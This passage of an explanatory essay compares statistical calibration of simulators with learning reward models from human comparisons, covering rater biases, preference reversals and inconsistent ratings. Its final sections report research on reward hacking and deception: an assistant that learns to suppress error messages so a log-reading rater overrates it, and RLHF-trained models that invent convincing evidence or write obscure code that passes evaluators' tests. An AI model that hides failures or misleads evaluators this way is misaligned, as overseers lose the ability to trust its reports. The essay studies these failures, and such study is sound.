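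Hong and colleagues found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The unknown parameter was the pad's horizontal position. They simulated players with false beliefs about engine power and players who were still learning, then recorded 10 real people. The real players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate these players and treated it as the true human policy. They then inferred the reward using a series of assumed choice models that mixed this policy with near-optimal play. The error in the inferred reward fell as the imitation policy's share of the mix rose.

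That is evidence that real human errors need not be adversarial, but the experiment made improvement easy because each better model contained more of the right answer. In practice, a psychologist who corrects for one bias may leave uncorrected another that the first had partly cancelled. Skalse and Abate report that Chan and colleagues, who tested many models from behavioural psychology, also found that reducing misspecification can reduce the reward error.

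The negative and positive results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions. The corridor payments change the reward without changing the predicted behaviour, so they leave the log-probability unchanged. That makes c zero and leaves no single best-fitting reward, so Hong and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply. Their experiments avoided the problem by leaving only one number unknown. Skalse and Abate object that real rewards are seldom unique and that nobody has established when strong concavity holds. But their own definition lets a single strange pair of rewards void the guarantee. They acknowledge that restricting the possible rewards might remove such pairs, as long as the true reward is still allowed.

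The two groups also measure different things. If the inferred gap between two answers is within 0.8 of the truth, the parameter error is bounded, but a true gap of 0.5 could still be inferred as negative. Statisticians have found a similar contrast in Bayesian inverse problems, which include calibration. Hong and colleagues cite one proof that two similar models can lead to opposite conclusions, and another that inference is stable under a different measure of similarity.

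### Prior knowledge about the error

Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan recovered the efficiency of their friction machine by building facts about friction into the prior for the discrepancy. The method in *Physical Parameter Calibration* (Li and Xiong, 2022) requires less detailed knowledge. It splits the gap between reality and the simulator into a part caused by a wrong parameter value and a part that would remain at the true value. Li and Xiong prove that a single parameter is identifiable if the analyst fixes the average of the second part in advance and a wrong parameter value shifts the average gap. With several parameters, the analyst has to fix averages over several regions.

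Call this average c. Over efforts from 0 to 4, the friction machine's real output averages 1.149 and the simulator's averages 2β, so

β = (1.149 − c) / 2

Li and Xiong suggest setting c = 0 when the analyst has no better information, which here gives an efficiency of 0.575. The correct c is −0.15, which gives 0.65, while +0.15 would give 0.50. All three values allow a perfect fit, so fitting the data cannot determine which is right. Li and Xiong acknowledge that changing the constraint changes the definition of the parameter.

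In reward learning, the corresponding step is to limit the size of a known bias. In the example with three answers, let b be the strength of the length bias, with 0 for no bias and 1 for the full bonus in the second explanation. The rewards that fit the data are then

r(A) = 1.5 − 1.5b, r(B) = 0.5, r(C) = b

A is the best answer when b is below 0.6, and C is best when b is above it. A rough limit on b could therefore settle which answer to favour, even if the exact rewards remained uncertain.

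Such limits are harder to justify for people than for machines. A machine at rest does no work, so the analyst knows one input where the discrepancy is zero. Comparing answers of equal length removes the length bias, but raters may still favour confident wording or flattery, and no comparison is known to be free of every bias. The direction in which friction acts is also known from physics, but raters may favour long answers on one topic and short ones on another.

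### An error that the parameter cannot imitate

Plumlee's remedy is to allow only discrepancies that a change in the parameter could not produce. Formally, the discrepancy must be orthogonal to the simulator's gradient:

∫ δ(x) · ∂η(x, θ)/∂θ dx = 0

The gradient is how much the output at each input changes with a small change in θ. For the friction machine, the gradient is the effort x, so the discrepancy cannot be proportional to effort, and the efficiency θ must account for any such pattern in the data.

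Tuo (2017), in *Adjustments to Computer Models via Projected Kernel Calibration*, builds this condition into the Gaussian process by taking a random function from the usual prior and subtracting its component along the gradient. The remainder is also a Gaussian process, whose kernel can be computed from the original one. Tuo proves that the resulting estimate of θ is as efficient as L₂ calibration when data are plentiful. The method also has a Bayesian version, which gives a range of plausible values without a large-sample approximation. This is useful because physical experiments are often expensive and measurements few.

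The method still targets the L₂ projection, the value of θ at which a small change no longer reduces the average squared error. Setting the derivative of that error to zero gives the condition above. Friction violates this condition at the true efficiency of 0.65, because the discrepancy there is negative at every positive effort, so the method converges to about 0.57. It solves the identifiability problem, but it estimates the best-fitting efficiency rather than the physical one.

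This remedy has an exact counterpart for comparisons. Raising answer A's reward by 1 adds 1 to the log-odds of choosing A in each of its comparisons and leaves all other comparisons unchanged. If all pairs count equally, a bias orthogonal to every such change must sum to zero over each answer's comparisons. Such a bias is the cyclic part κ in the decomposition of Jiang and colleagues. Requiring orthogonality therefore makes every bias that a reward could express part of the reward, including the whole length bonus.

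A flexible reward model without a discrepancy term already does roughly the same. Adding an orthogonal discrepancy term would show how much of the data no reward can explain and might improve predictions of what raters choose, but it would not stop a language model from learning to write long answers.

### Several outputs with one parameter

An engineer can also measure more than one output of the same system. Contact resistance affects the voltage between the electrodes as well as the size of the weld nugget. If the discrepancies of the two outputs are independent in the prior, and the data are plentiful, the posterior becomes

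p(θ | data) ∝ π(θ) · π₁( ζ₁ − η₁(·, θ) ) · π₂( ζ₂ − η₂(·, θ) )

where the subscripts refer to the two outputs. Every θ still fits perfectly, but a resistance far from the truth now usually needs large discrepancies in both outputs, which the prior makes less plausible than one.

How much this helps depends on whether the discrepancies have separate causes. Outputs that omit the same physics will tend to have correlated errors. Suppose each output gives an estimate whose error has a standard deviation of 0.08. Averaging the estimates from four outputs halves this to 0.04 if their errors are uncorrelated. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the result is 0.063, and adding more outputs cannot bring it below 0.057.

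In reward learning, the counterpart of different outputs would be different kinds of human evidence, such as comparisons, demonstrations and corrections. Skalse and Abate recommend combining sources and point to earlier work that used both preferences and demonstrations to learn Atari games. They also cite a proof by Cao and colleagues that observing people's behaviour in several environments can reduce the ambiguity of a reward, though the proof assumes a particular choice model.

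One person produces all the evidence, so the same mistake can appear in every source. Someone who believes that antibiotics cure colds will prefer an answer that recommends them, write such an answer when asked for a demonstration, and add the recommendation when correcting someone else's answer. Each source also needs its own model of human choice, and adding tasks does not rule out the sign-flipped reward −R.

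### Learning the biases

Shah and colleagues tried to learn people's biases instead of specifying them in advance. They simulated twelve demonstrators in 14 × 14 grid worlds. Six acted without random noise. One of these was optimal, and the others were short-sighted, misjudged probabilities or discounted the future hyperbolically. The other six demonstrators were noisy versions of the first six. The planner was a value iteration network, a neural network whose layers imitate a standard planning algorithm that passes information about rewards from each square to its neighbours.

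The first method trained the planner on 7,000 tasks with known rewards, then held it fixed and inferred the rewards for 1,000 other tasks. The second method, which had no known rewards, started from a network trained to imitate simulated optimal behaviour, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together.

The researchers had an agent plan with the reward each method inferred, then scored the method by the true reward the agent obtained, as a percentage of the maximum. Averaged over the demonstrators, learning the planner scored 89.5 per cent with known rewards and 86.4 per cent without them. The same network scored 79.7 per cent when it assumed Boltzmann rationality and 67.0 per cent when it assumed optimality. Learning the demonstrators' biases therefore worked better than assuming the wrong ones.

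Shah and colleagues then replaced the network with an exact planning algorithm, which scored 98.1 per cent for the optimal demonstrator, compared with 86.9 per cent for the planner learned from known rewards. A planner has to be flexible and differentiable to learn an unknown bias by gradient descent, and this network met those requirements by planning only approximately. It ran ten rounds of updates, probably too few for distant rewards to influence every square. Shah and colleagues concluded that the loss from approximate planning was much larger than the benefit of learning biases.

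In the full results, the exact planner beat both learned planners for all six demonstrators without noise, including the biased ones. But it assumed that people make no random errors, and its score fell to 8.7 per cent for two of the noisy demonstrators. It averaged 71.9 per cent over all twelve demonstrators, below both learned planners. The experiment did not include an exact planner that allows for noise, which might have beaten all three.

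The results for the optimal demonstrator also show how little good predictions reveal about the reward:

| Planner | Actions predicted correctly in new grids | Reward obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Exact algorithm | 25.7% | 98.1% |
| Network, started near optimal | 63.6% | 88.5% |
| Network, no such start | 72.4% | 2.6% |

The network with no starting assumption predicted behaviour best but recovered almost none of the reward. The exact planner's low accuracy is partly an artefact, because several actions are often equally good and the demonstrator takes only one.

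### What could support a normative assumption

Both of Shah and colleagues' methods depend on what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, either about how rational people are or about what they want in some tasks. Such an assumption acts like a discrepancy prior, because it makes some explanations of the same behaviour more plausible than others before there are any data.

An engineer can test a discrepancy prior by measuring contact resistance separately on a sample, running the simulator with that value, and checking whether its errors have the size and shape the prior implies. A more detailed simulator can provide similar evidence. The result may not hold for other metals or currents, but more measurements could test that.

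Tasks with agreed answers offer the nearest equivalent for people. A developer could ask raters to compare solutions to arithmetic problems and count how often they choose a confident wrong one. If confidence adds 0.4 to the log-odds of choosing a solution, the developer might subtract 0.4 for confident answers on other topics. This requires that raters have the same bias on those topics. Shah and colleagues consider their own version of this assumption strong, because people may use different mental shortcuts in different tasks. Testing raters on more tasks with known answers could show how much the bias varies.

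As with padded answers, these tests measure an effect but don't show that it is a mistake outside arithmetic. A patient choosing between treatments may reasonably prefer a doctor's clear recommendation to a list of possibilities, and subtracting 0.4 would then remove part of what the patient wants.

Developers could also ask raters whether they stand by their choices. If a rater withdraws a choice after learning that the answer's length influenced it, that is some reason to treat the influence as a bias. This assumes that people's considered judgements reflect their wishes better than their first reactions do. Most people would probably accept that assumption, but a rater may also withdraw a choice merely because the question implied that it was wrong.

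## Whether there is a true reward to estimate

Asking raters whether they stand by their choices assumes that there is a fact about what they want, and so does any claim that a developer has learned the wrong reward. Some simulator parameters have no true value, and statisticians treat them differently from parameters that do.

### Physical and tuning parameters

O’Hagan distinguishes physical parameters from tuning parameters. A physical parameter has a true value, which analysts often want to know. They adjust a tuning parameter to make the simulator fit reality better, and they aren't really interested in its "true" value.

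mogp-emulator's *Discussion*, a documentation page about the best value of a simulator's input, gives gravitational acceleration as a physical example. Its best value is the real one, 9.81 m/s². A tuning parameter stands in for a process that is poorly understood or too complex to model accurately. Its best value is the one that makes the simulator perform best "in some appropriately defined sense", so it depends on how the analyst defines performance.

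Gravitational acceleration doesn't depend on the falling-object simulator, because we can also measure it by timing a pendulum. Both methods give the same value, which existed before anyone measured it. If a reward is physical in this sense, two ways of measuring the same preference should agree, incidental details of the question shouldn't change the answer, and people should have the preference before anyone asks about it.

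### Choosing a bet and pricing it

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, measured the same preferences in two ways. They showed 173 students pairs of imaginary bets with roughly equal expected values and asked which bet in each pair they would rather play. In one pair, the safer bet offered a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1. The riskier one offered a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2. About an hour later, the students saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price they would sell each one for.

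If people's choices and prices both came from one underlying value, people would put the higher price on the bet they had chosen. Instead, 127 of the 173 students put the higher price on the riskier bet in every pair where they had chosen the safer one. The opposite reversal was rare.

Random error cannot explain this pattern. Overall, the students chose the safer bet 51 per cent of the time but gave it the higher price only 12 per cent of the time. If each student had one true preference per pair and made occasional errors in both tasks, pricing errors would pull the observed share towards one half, so the true share preferring the safer bet could be at most 12 per cent. More than half of the choices would then have to be errors for the safer bet to be chosen 51 per cent of the time. Lichtenstein and Slovic also rejected this explanation with a formal test. The students were not indifferent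 either, since they rated their preferences as fairly strong, and just as strong when their choices and prices disagreed.

Lichtenstein and Slovic think people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting downwards, usually by too little. On average, the students priced the riskier bets $3.56 above their expected value and the safer ones 7 cents below. In a second experiment, with different bets, people named the most they would pay for a bet instead of the least they would accept for it. These participants did not overprice the riskier bets, and reversals were less common, so even buying and selling prices differ.

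The effect persisted in a third experiment, in which 14 students received careful instructions and played the bets for money. Eleven of them still reversed at least once. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic also found reversals among casino patrons in Las Vegas, including for bets with a negative expected value.

Ratings and comparisons of AI answers allow a similar test. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) defines feedback as consistent if the answer with the higher rating also wins a direct comparison. *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023) gives a reason to expect some disagreement. It argues that a rating varies with the wording of the question, the rater's mood and the reference points available, so it doesn't reflect one true degree of preference.

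Wording can change choices as well as ratings. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that human feedback may not reflect genuine preferences. They cite Tversky and Kahneman's finding that people choose differently depending on whether they read of a 90 per cent survival rate or a 10 per cent mortality rate, although the two contain the same information.

### Answers from people without an opinion

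These experiments show that preferences depend on the method of asking, but they don't rule out that people have some preference before they are asked. Ghafouri and colleagues also review evidence that people sometimes have none. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people's survey answers on several political issues correlated only weakly with their own later answers. Many respondents seemed to answer almost at random, which is hard to explain as people changing their minds.

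Converse's explanation was that many respondents had no opinion. Researchers call answers given without an opinion non-attitudes. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. A constructed preference differs because the person weighs real considerations, but only those the question brings to mind. Someone judging an AI's refusal to discuss a politician might think of fairness on one day and unhelpfulness on the next.

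Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether people recognise their own choices between AI answers. Fifty participants compared pairs of answers and then explained their choices. On four trials per participant, the explanation page presented the rejected answer as the one they had chosen. Participants failed to detect 91 per cent of these 200 swaps. One person chose an answer that connected the name "morning star" with Venus, but after the swap praised an answer that called Lucifer a planet as specific and accurate.

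This is good evidence that people's explanations are unreliable, but weaker evidence that they had no preference when they chose. They may have forgotten which answer they picked, or trusted the page to show it correctly. Some of their explanations still fitted the original choice, and nine people who had reported no swaps during the task described the manipulation afterwards. An ordinary annotation system would also have recorded the original choice correctly.

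### How consistent are the ratings that developers use?

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for similar problems in two existing datasets. One was PRISM, whose participants scored language models' answers during conversations. They searched for near-identical exchanges that the same person had scored more than once, and counted a difference of at least 15 points on a 100-point scale as inconsistent. In their main analysis, 136 of 683 pairs (20 per cent) were inconsistent. But a robustness check with the same similarity threshold covered 43,933 pairs and found 55 per cent inconsistent, so it is unclear how common the problem is in PRISM.

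In 44 of the 136 inconsistent pairs, the prompt, the answer and the model were all identical. The scores differed by 35 points on average. The researchers sorted these cases by hand:

| Classification | Cases | Example | Scores by one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | "Hello", answered with an offer of help | 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 |
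| Measurement artefact | 4 | An answer that only repeated the prompt | 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | Agreement with a statement about people who lead insurrections | 63 and 85 |

The scores are facts about the data, but the researchers used their own judgement to classify them. They called a case a non-attitude if they could think of no plausible reason to prefer a higher or lower score. All 18 cases of generic content, such as greetings and thanks, were classified this way. A person who scores a greeting 10 and then 100 may have no preference, or may have been careless with the scale. The researchers examined only inconsistent scores, so the 25 cases don't show what share of all ratings are non-attitudes.

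The other dataset was *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people each rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. The researchers deliberately included many borderline prompts and asked people to rate them by their own values. The ratings are judgements of harm rather than preferences between answers, but developers use both kinds of data.

No prompt appears twice in PluriHarms, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared prompts with similar meanings. They considered three pairs equivalent, but in 17 per cent of the 281 paired ratings for those prompts, the two scores differed by more than 30 points. The most extreme case involved two requests for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems. One person gave 100 to the version that mentioned ignoring alarms and 0 to the one that mentioned suppressing automatic shutdown.

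Much of this variation would cancel in an average over many raters. For two of the equivalent pairs, the average ratings were within about one point, even though individuals often differed. For the reactor pair, the averages were 80 and 65, a gap that more raters would not remove. Either the wording systematically changed the raters' judgements or the raters saw a real difference between the requests. We cannot tell from the data which explanation is right, because a single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent.

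### What happens when inconsistent raters are removed

Ghafouri and colleagues claim that removing inconsistent raters from PluriHarms flips the majority harm label for 18.6 per cent of prompts and shifts the mean rating by 13.2 points.

The more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings that averaged 13.2 points higher than those of the less consistent half. With halves of equal size, the overall average lies midway between the two, so removing the less consistent half would raise it by about 6.6 points.

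To measure changes in labels, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters and took their majority verdict, with 50 as the threshold for harm. The label changed for 17 of the 150 prompts (11 per cent) when they drew only from the more consistent half of raters, and for 11 prompts when they drew only from the less consistent half. The headline figure probably comes from adding the two counts, which gives 28 prompts, or 18.7 per cent. Removing inconsistent raters therefore seems to change about one label in nine, rather than almost one in five.

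There is also a problem with how they measured consistency. They sorted the prompts into themes and, for each rater and theme, calculated

inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / average variance of random sets of that rater's scores

A ratio near 1 means that a rater's scores vary as much within a theme as across random prompts. Most raters averaged below 1, which suggests that their judgements had some structure. But the scores within a theme are for different prompts, so variation among them doesn't necessarily mean that a rater is inconsistent. A rater who gives every privacy prompt 100 has a ratio of zero. A rater who gives 90 to a request for a stranger's medical records and 20 to a question about how schools store grades has a higher ratio, but may be drawing sensible distinctions and might repeat both scores exactly.

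This could also explain part of the link between consistency and strictness. Raters who give the maximum score to almost everything in a serious theme will look both strict and consistent, while more permissive raters who reserve high scores for the worst prompts will look inconsistent.

The exercise shows that harm labels for borderline prompts depend on whose ratings the developer keeps, but not that the raters kept are right or that those removed had no real opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet established whether such filtering improves a reward model. Li and colleagues regard much of the disagreement in the same data as a difference in values. They found that traits such as education and experience of online toxicity predicted harm ratings, although traits alone explained only about 2 per cent of the variance.

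Even repeating questions would measure the stability of a rater's answers rather than their correctness. A rater who always interprets "helpful" as "informative" will answer consistently, but may be judging a different quality from the one the developer meant.

### Some preferences are stable

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better, as it is in many comparisons. For example, most people who want to know who the president of South Africa is will prefer the right name to a wrong one, however a developer phrases the question.

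Some preferences about less obvious matters are also coherent. In *Consensus and fragmentation in academic publication preferences* (2026), academics compared pairs of publication venues, and an algorithm inferred a ranking for each person. Only about 3 per cent of choices contradicted the person's inferred ranking, and 56 per cent of respondents never contradicted theirs. The algorithm fitted each ranking to the same choices, so these figures show whether preferences are coherent, but not whether they last. They suggest that a single score per option can describe a person's detailed preferences well.

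### Treating variation as a weak preference

Random-utility models, such as the Bradley–Terry model, assume that the value a person attaches to an option varies from one occasion to the next. On this view, someone who chooses A over B in 75 per cent of cases has a weak preference for A, and the reward gap of 1.1 describes its strength. The person doesn't need to have a fixed answer in mind before each question.

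Loomes and Pogrebna (2017), in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, tested this idea on bets like those of Lichtenstein and Slovic. The safer bet had a 70 per cent chance of winning £15 and the riskier one had a 30 per cent chance of winning £40. Each of the 101 participants chose between each bet and nine sure amounts, from £4 to £12, four times per amount. Loomes and Pogrebna then estimated the bet's value to that person as

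£3.50 + £0.25 × (number of times the person chose the bet)

Someone who chose a bet in 22 of the 36 comparisons therefore valued it at £9. The median value was just over £9 for the safer bet and £7 for the riskier one, and people chose the safer bet in 83 per cent of direct comparisons. The values of 10 of the 101 people contradicted their direct choices. Such reversals largely disappeared when the researchers inferred values from repeated choices, but remained very common when people stated their values directly.

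The result is encouraging for learning a reward from comparisons, since a single scale can summarise a person's choices quite well once we allow for random variation. But the scale still does not match the prices the same person states. The random-utility view therefore explains inconsistency within one method of asking better than it explains the mismatch between methods.

Ghafouri and colleagues accept the random-utility view for many constructed preferences, but they point out two cases that it fails to distinguish from real preferences. An even split may come from someone who cares about both answers equally or from someone with no opinion. Choices may also vary with features that a reward model should ignore, such as wording or order.

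Even if we define the reward by an average, it depends on how often each wording is used. Suppose people prefer A to B 90 per cent of the time with one wording and 60 per cent with another. If a developer uses the two wordings equally often, the overall rate is 75 per cent and the implied reward gap is 1.1. If four fifths of the questions use the first wording, the rate is 84 per cent and the gap is 1.7. Tuo and Wu's best-predicting parameter depends on the range of inputs in the same way.

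### Parameters whose true value is a convention

Physical parameters are not always as well defined as gravitational acceleration. O'Hagan calls his cooling parameter physical, but its true value of 0.413 depends on a definition he had to choose. He could instead have defined it as the value that makes the simulated temperature peak at the right time, which is 0.447.

Engineers can work with such effective quantities, so the lack of an independent true value doesn't by itself make a reward useless. But O'Hagan's two possible definitions differ by only 8 per cent, whereas for many of Lichtenstein and Slovic's students, the safer bet would rank first if value were defined by choices and the riskier bet if it were defined by prices.

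A tuning parameter only has to work inside its simulator, but developers use the learned reward without the choice model. They therefore need a reason to think the reward represents something worth maximising.

### Idealised preferences as the target

The true reward might be what people would want under better conditions, for instance if they knew the relevant facts, reasoned consistently and had time to reflect. Developers would then have a target that doesn't change with the wording of the question.

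Lichtenstein and Slovic's third experiment shows how such reflection might work. After the experiment, they interviewed the 11 students who had reversed and urged them to resolve the inconsistency. If a student resisted, they explained a money pump, a series of trades that exploits the reversal. Suppose a student prices the riskier bet at 500 points and the safer bet at 400, but would rather play the safer one. The experimenter sells the student the riskier bet for 500, lets the student swap it for the safer bet, and buys the safer bet back for 400. The student has lost 100 points without playing either bet, and the experimenter can start again.

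Six students changed at least one answer after a little persuasion, and three more did so after hearing about the money pump. Two refused, insisting that their original answers reflected their true feelings. Lichtenstein and Slovic say one need not call the reversals irrational, because quick methods of judgement save effort and usually work well enough when nobody is trying to exploit them.

Most of these students, then, did revise their answers on reflection. But consistency doesn't determine which answer to revise. A student can either lower the price they put on the riskier bet or choose to play it, and these two changes rank the bets in opposite orders. The interviewers also became more insistent when students resisted, so some students may have given in to pressure rather than been persuaded by argument.

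A definition of idealised preferences has to specify how much information people would receive, how long they would reflect and what kinds of persuasion would be allowed. Reasonable people will disagree about these conditions, and nobody can observe what most raters would choose under them. The definition is a normative assumption, like those Armstrong and Mindermann found necessary for separating a reward from a bias.

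### Discrepancy without a true reward

Model discrepancy depends on the true or best parameter value. If there is no true reward, a developer has to say what "best" means before applying the concept of model discrepancy to human choices.

The best reward could be defined as the one that most accurately predicts choices over a given mix of prompts, wordings and raters. The discrepancy is then whatever no reward can reproduce, such as cyclic preferences. Enough data of the right kind would determine this reward, but it would still include any general preference raters have for long answers.

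A developer who asks the same questions in several ways can also measure how much the method of asking matters. With c for the method, the model is

logit P_c(A over B) = r(A) − r(B) + δ_c(A, B)

where the δ_c average to zero over the methods. In the example with two wordings, the log-odds are 2.2 and 0.4. The reward gap is then 1.3, and the discrepancies are +0.9 and −0.9. This version treats the effects of wording as error, but a bias that is equally strong under every wording remains in r.

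If the best reward is an idealised one, the discrepancy is the gap between the choices people actually make and those they would make under the ideal conditions. Only this version can count a bias as an error when everyone has it and it appears however they are asked. The size of the discrepancy depends on how the ideal is defined, so two developers could agree on every fact about how raters choose and still disagree about how biased the raters are.

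## Reward models as estimates of values and as predictors of judgements

Two developers who disagree about how biased raters are can train the same network on the same comparisons but interpret its scores differently. One may treat the scores as estimates of how good each answer is, a hidden quantity that causes the raters' judgements. This is the parameter reading, because it gives the scores the role that contact resistance has in a weld. The other may treat the network as a cheap substitute for the raters, which should return the same verdicts they would, including their mistakes. This is the emulator reading.

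Descriptions of reward learning often combine the two readings. Liu and colleagues treat the raters' choices as labels that a model should learn to predict, and in the same sentence give the goal as inferring a latent reward. Treating the reward as a parameter to be estimated requires more assumptions. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) lists three: each person has a preference between the answers, the task captures that preference, and combining the raters' choices recovers the true signal. An emulator needs none of these assumptions, since it only has to match what people choose.

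### One network for two jobs

When analysts calibrate a simulator, they treat predicting the program's output and estimating its unknown inputs as separate tasks. An emulator of the welding program takes a load, a current and a contact resistance and quickly returns an approximate nugget size. Analysts check it against further runs of the program, and it should reproduce the program's faults, including peak temperatures that are too high. A good emulator speeds up the search for the right contact resistance, but it is not itself an estimate of that resistance.

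In reward learning, the expensive function is a person's judgement. The reward model and the Bradley–Terry formula together emulate it, since they take two answers and return the probability that a rater prefers the first. Developers then drop the formula and use the reward model alone as a measure of how good an answer is. With a reliability of 1, the raters' log-odds are

r(A) − r(B) + b(A) − b(B) + κ(A, B)

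where b is the part of their bias that amounts to a score for each answer and κ is the cyclic part. On the parameter reading, the network should output r. On the emulator reading, it should output r + b, or something close to it, and any failure to learn b is an error. If raters favour long answers for no good reason, a network that ignores length is therefore a better estimate of the reward and a worse emulator.

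A network that only had to predict choices could take both answers and return a probability directly, as general preference models do, without scoring either answer. It could then reproduce κ too. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) gives a toy example in which a true score exists and this flexibility makes estimates less precise. The direct method estimates each pair from that pair's ratings alone, while the scoring method pools all the comparisons that involve each answer. With ten answers and equally noisy log-odds for every pair, pooling cuts the standard error of a reward gap by more than half. A score can therefore be useful purely for prediction, so the fact that scores predict well is not evidence that they measure value.

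### What the training loss rewards

Suppose a share q of raters prefer A to B and the model predicts a share p. The average loss over many such comparisons is

−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p) = H(q) + KL(q ‖ p)

H(q), the entropy of the raters' choices, comes from their disagreement, and no model can reduce it. The second term is zero only when p equals q, so training favours the model that predicts what raters choose, whatever made them choose it.

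In the earlier example with three answers, raters preferred A to B, B to C and A to C, with log-odds of 1.0, 0.5 and 1.5. Suppose that a bias towards length explains this, so that the true rewards are 0, 0.5 and 1. Under the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, four ways of predicting new choices compare as follows:

| Scores for A, B and C | Average loss | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5, 0.5, 0 (true reward plus length bonus) | 0.57 | 72% |
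| 10, 1, 0 | 1.65 | 72% |
| 0, 0.5, 1 (true reward) | 0.92 | 28% |
| Guessing | 0.69 | 50% |

A developer who picked the network with the best held-out accuracy, the share of new choices it predicts correctly, would reject the one that had recovered the true rewards. Accuracy is also the cruder of the two measures, because it depends only on which answer scores higher. It is the same for the first two rows, although a language model trained on one would behave very differently from a language model trained on the other. No model could exceed 72 per cent accuracy here, because raters disagree too much.

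The true rewards would also reach a loss of 0.57 if the choice model included the length bonus as a separate term. So the emulator fits the preference data better than the true rewards when the choice model omits the length bonus, and the two fit equally well when it includes the bonus.

*Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) notes that high accuracy on familiar kinds of comparison does not guarantee a well-aligned language model, and describes proposals to also judge reward models by the policies they produce. Judging the policies is a better test if someone can tell whether they are good. But if the judges have the same blind spots as the original raters, the test again measures how well the reward model emulates human judgements.

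### A rater who sees only the log

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed what happens when raters see only part of what an AI system did. Their rater forms beliefs about the rest, works out the reward to expect under those beliefs, and chooses by the Bradley–Terry rule. Let G(s) be the true total reward of a sequence of events s. If s fully determines what the rater sees, then standard reward learning with unlimited comparisons does not recover G. Up to a constant, it recovers

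G_obs(s) = the expected value of G, given what the rater sees of s

This function predicts every comparison perfectly. It measures how good events look to the rater, which is exactly what an emulator should do.

In their example, an assistant installs a graphics driver and can then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on graphics cards. The rater reads only a log. The driver is worth 1, and a successful CUDA installation adds 10. A failed one subtracts 5, or 6 if the assistant suppressed the error message. Suppose half of all attempts succeed. After a suppressed failure, the log shows only the driver, just as it would if the assistant had stopped there. If the rater thinks these two explanations equally likely, the log looks worth ½ × 1 + ½ × (−5) = −2. The real value is −5, and an openly reported failure is worth −4. The averages for each plan are:

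| Plan after installing the driver | True average reward | Average as it looks to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 |
| Try CUDA and show any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try CUDA and suppress any error | 3 | 4.5 |

Training on this rater's comparisons therefore produces an assistant that hides its failures, a behaviour Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation. To prevent this, the rater would have to be more than five-sixths sure that the assistant had hidden a failure when it produced such a log.

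A suspicious rater also causes trouble. Suppose CUDA installs only one time in ten and the rater is 90 per cent sure that a short log hides a failure. Stopping after the driver is then the best plan, with a true reward of 1, but the rater values it at −4.4. Trying CUDA openly is worth −2.5, and the rater values it correctly. The trained assistant will therefore make an attempt that usually fails, to show that it isn't hiding a failure. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, meaning that the assistant gives up true reward to stop the rater underestimating it. They proved that a policy that is best only by G_obs must show at least one of the two faults relative to one that is best only by G.

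A reward model meant only to emulate this rater is not in error. On the parameter reading, the choice model is wrong because it assumes that the rater sees everything, and the natural remedy is to correct it. Lang and colleagues did so in simulations by giving the learner the rater's exact beliefs. The learner then found the truly optimal policy in three of four settings, though they attribute one of these successes to luck. The exception was the setting in the table, where the assistant still suppressed errors. When CUDA installs successfully, the log looks the same whether or not the assistant was suppressing errors, so comparisons determine only a weighted average of the rewards for the two cases. A reward function that greatly favours success with suppression fits the comparisons as well as the true one, so the reward may not be identifiable even with a perfect model of the rater.

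### Evaluators who approve more wrong answers

Lang and colleagues specified their rater's beliefs, while *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested real people on tasks with known answers. The researchers used a standard method to train small language models on two tasks. In one, the models answered questions about long passages by choosing between the right option and the most tempting wrong one, then argued for their choice. In the other, they wrote programs. For each task, people judged the models' output on 250 questions. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes for each answer, and 10 students who could program had ten minutes for each program. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

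For the questions, the training reward came from a reward model fitted either to people's judgements of similar arguments or to general votes from Chatbot Arena. There were too few human ratings of programs to fit a reward model, so the researchers studied how their student evaluators worked and found that they mostly ran a few simple tests. The researchers therefore set the training reward to 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests and 0 otherwise. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' ratings, close to the 0.63 between one evaluator and another. Actual correctness had a correlation of only 0.49, so a developer who chose the reward that best predicted human ratings would have chosen the two simple tests over actual correctness.

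After training, the models gave correct answers hardly more often than before, but people approved of them more:

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

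The last column covers only the questions that a model got wrong both before and after training. In the first row, evaluators ended up wrong more often than right.

The training succeeded as emulation, because the approval came from real people rather than from the reward model. A check against fresh human ratings would have shown an improvement and so could not have revealed this kind of overoptimisation. But the training did not make the models more correct. On the questions, they had learned to invent convincing evidence and to argue consistently for a wrong option. On the programs, they wrote tangled code that was hard to read but passed the evaluators' own tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 27 per cent of the full set. The original model's program passed 58 per cent of the full set, but its error was easy to find.

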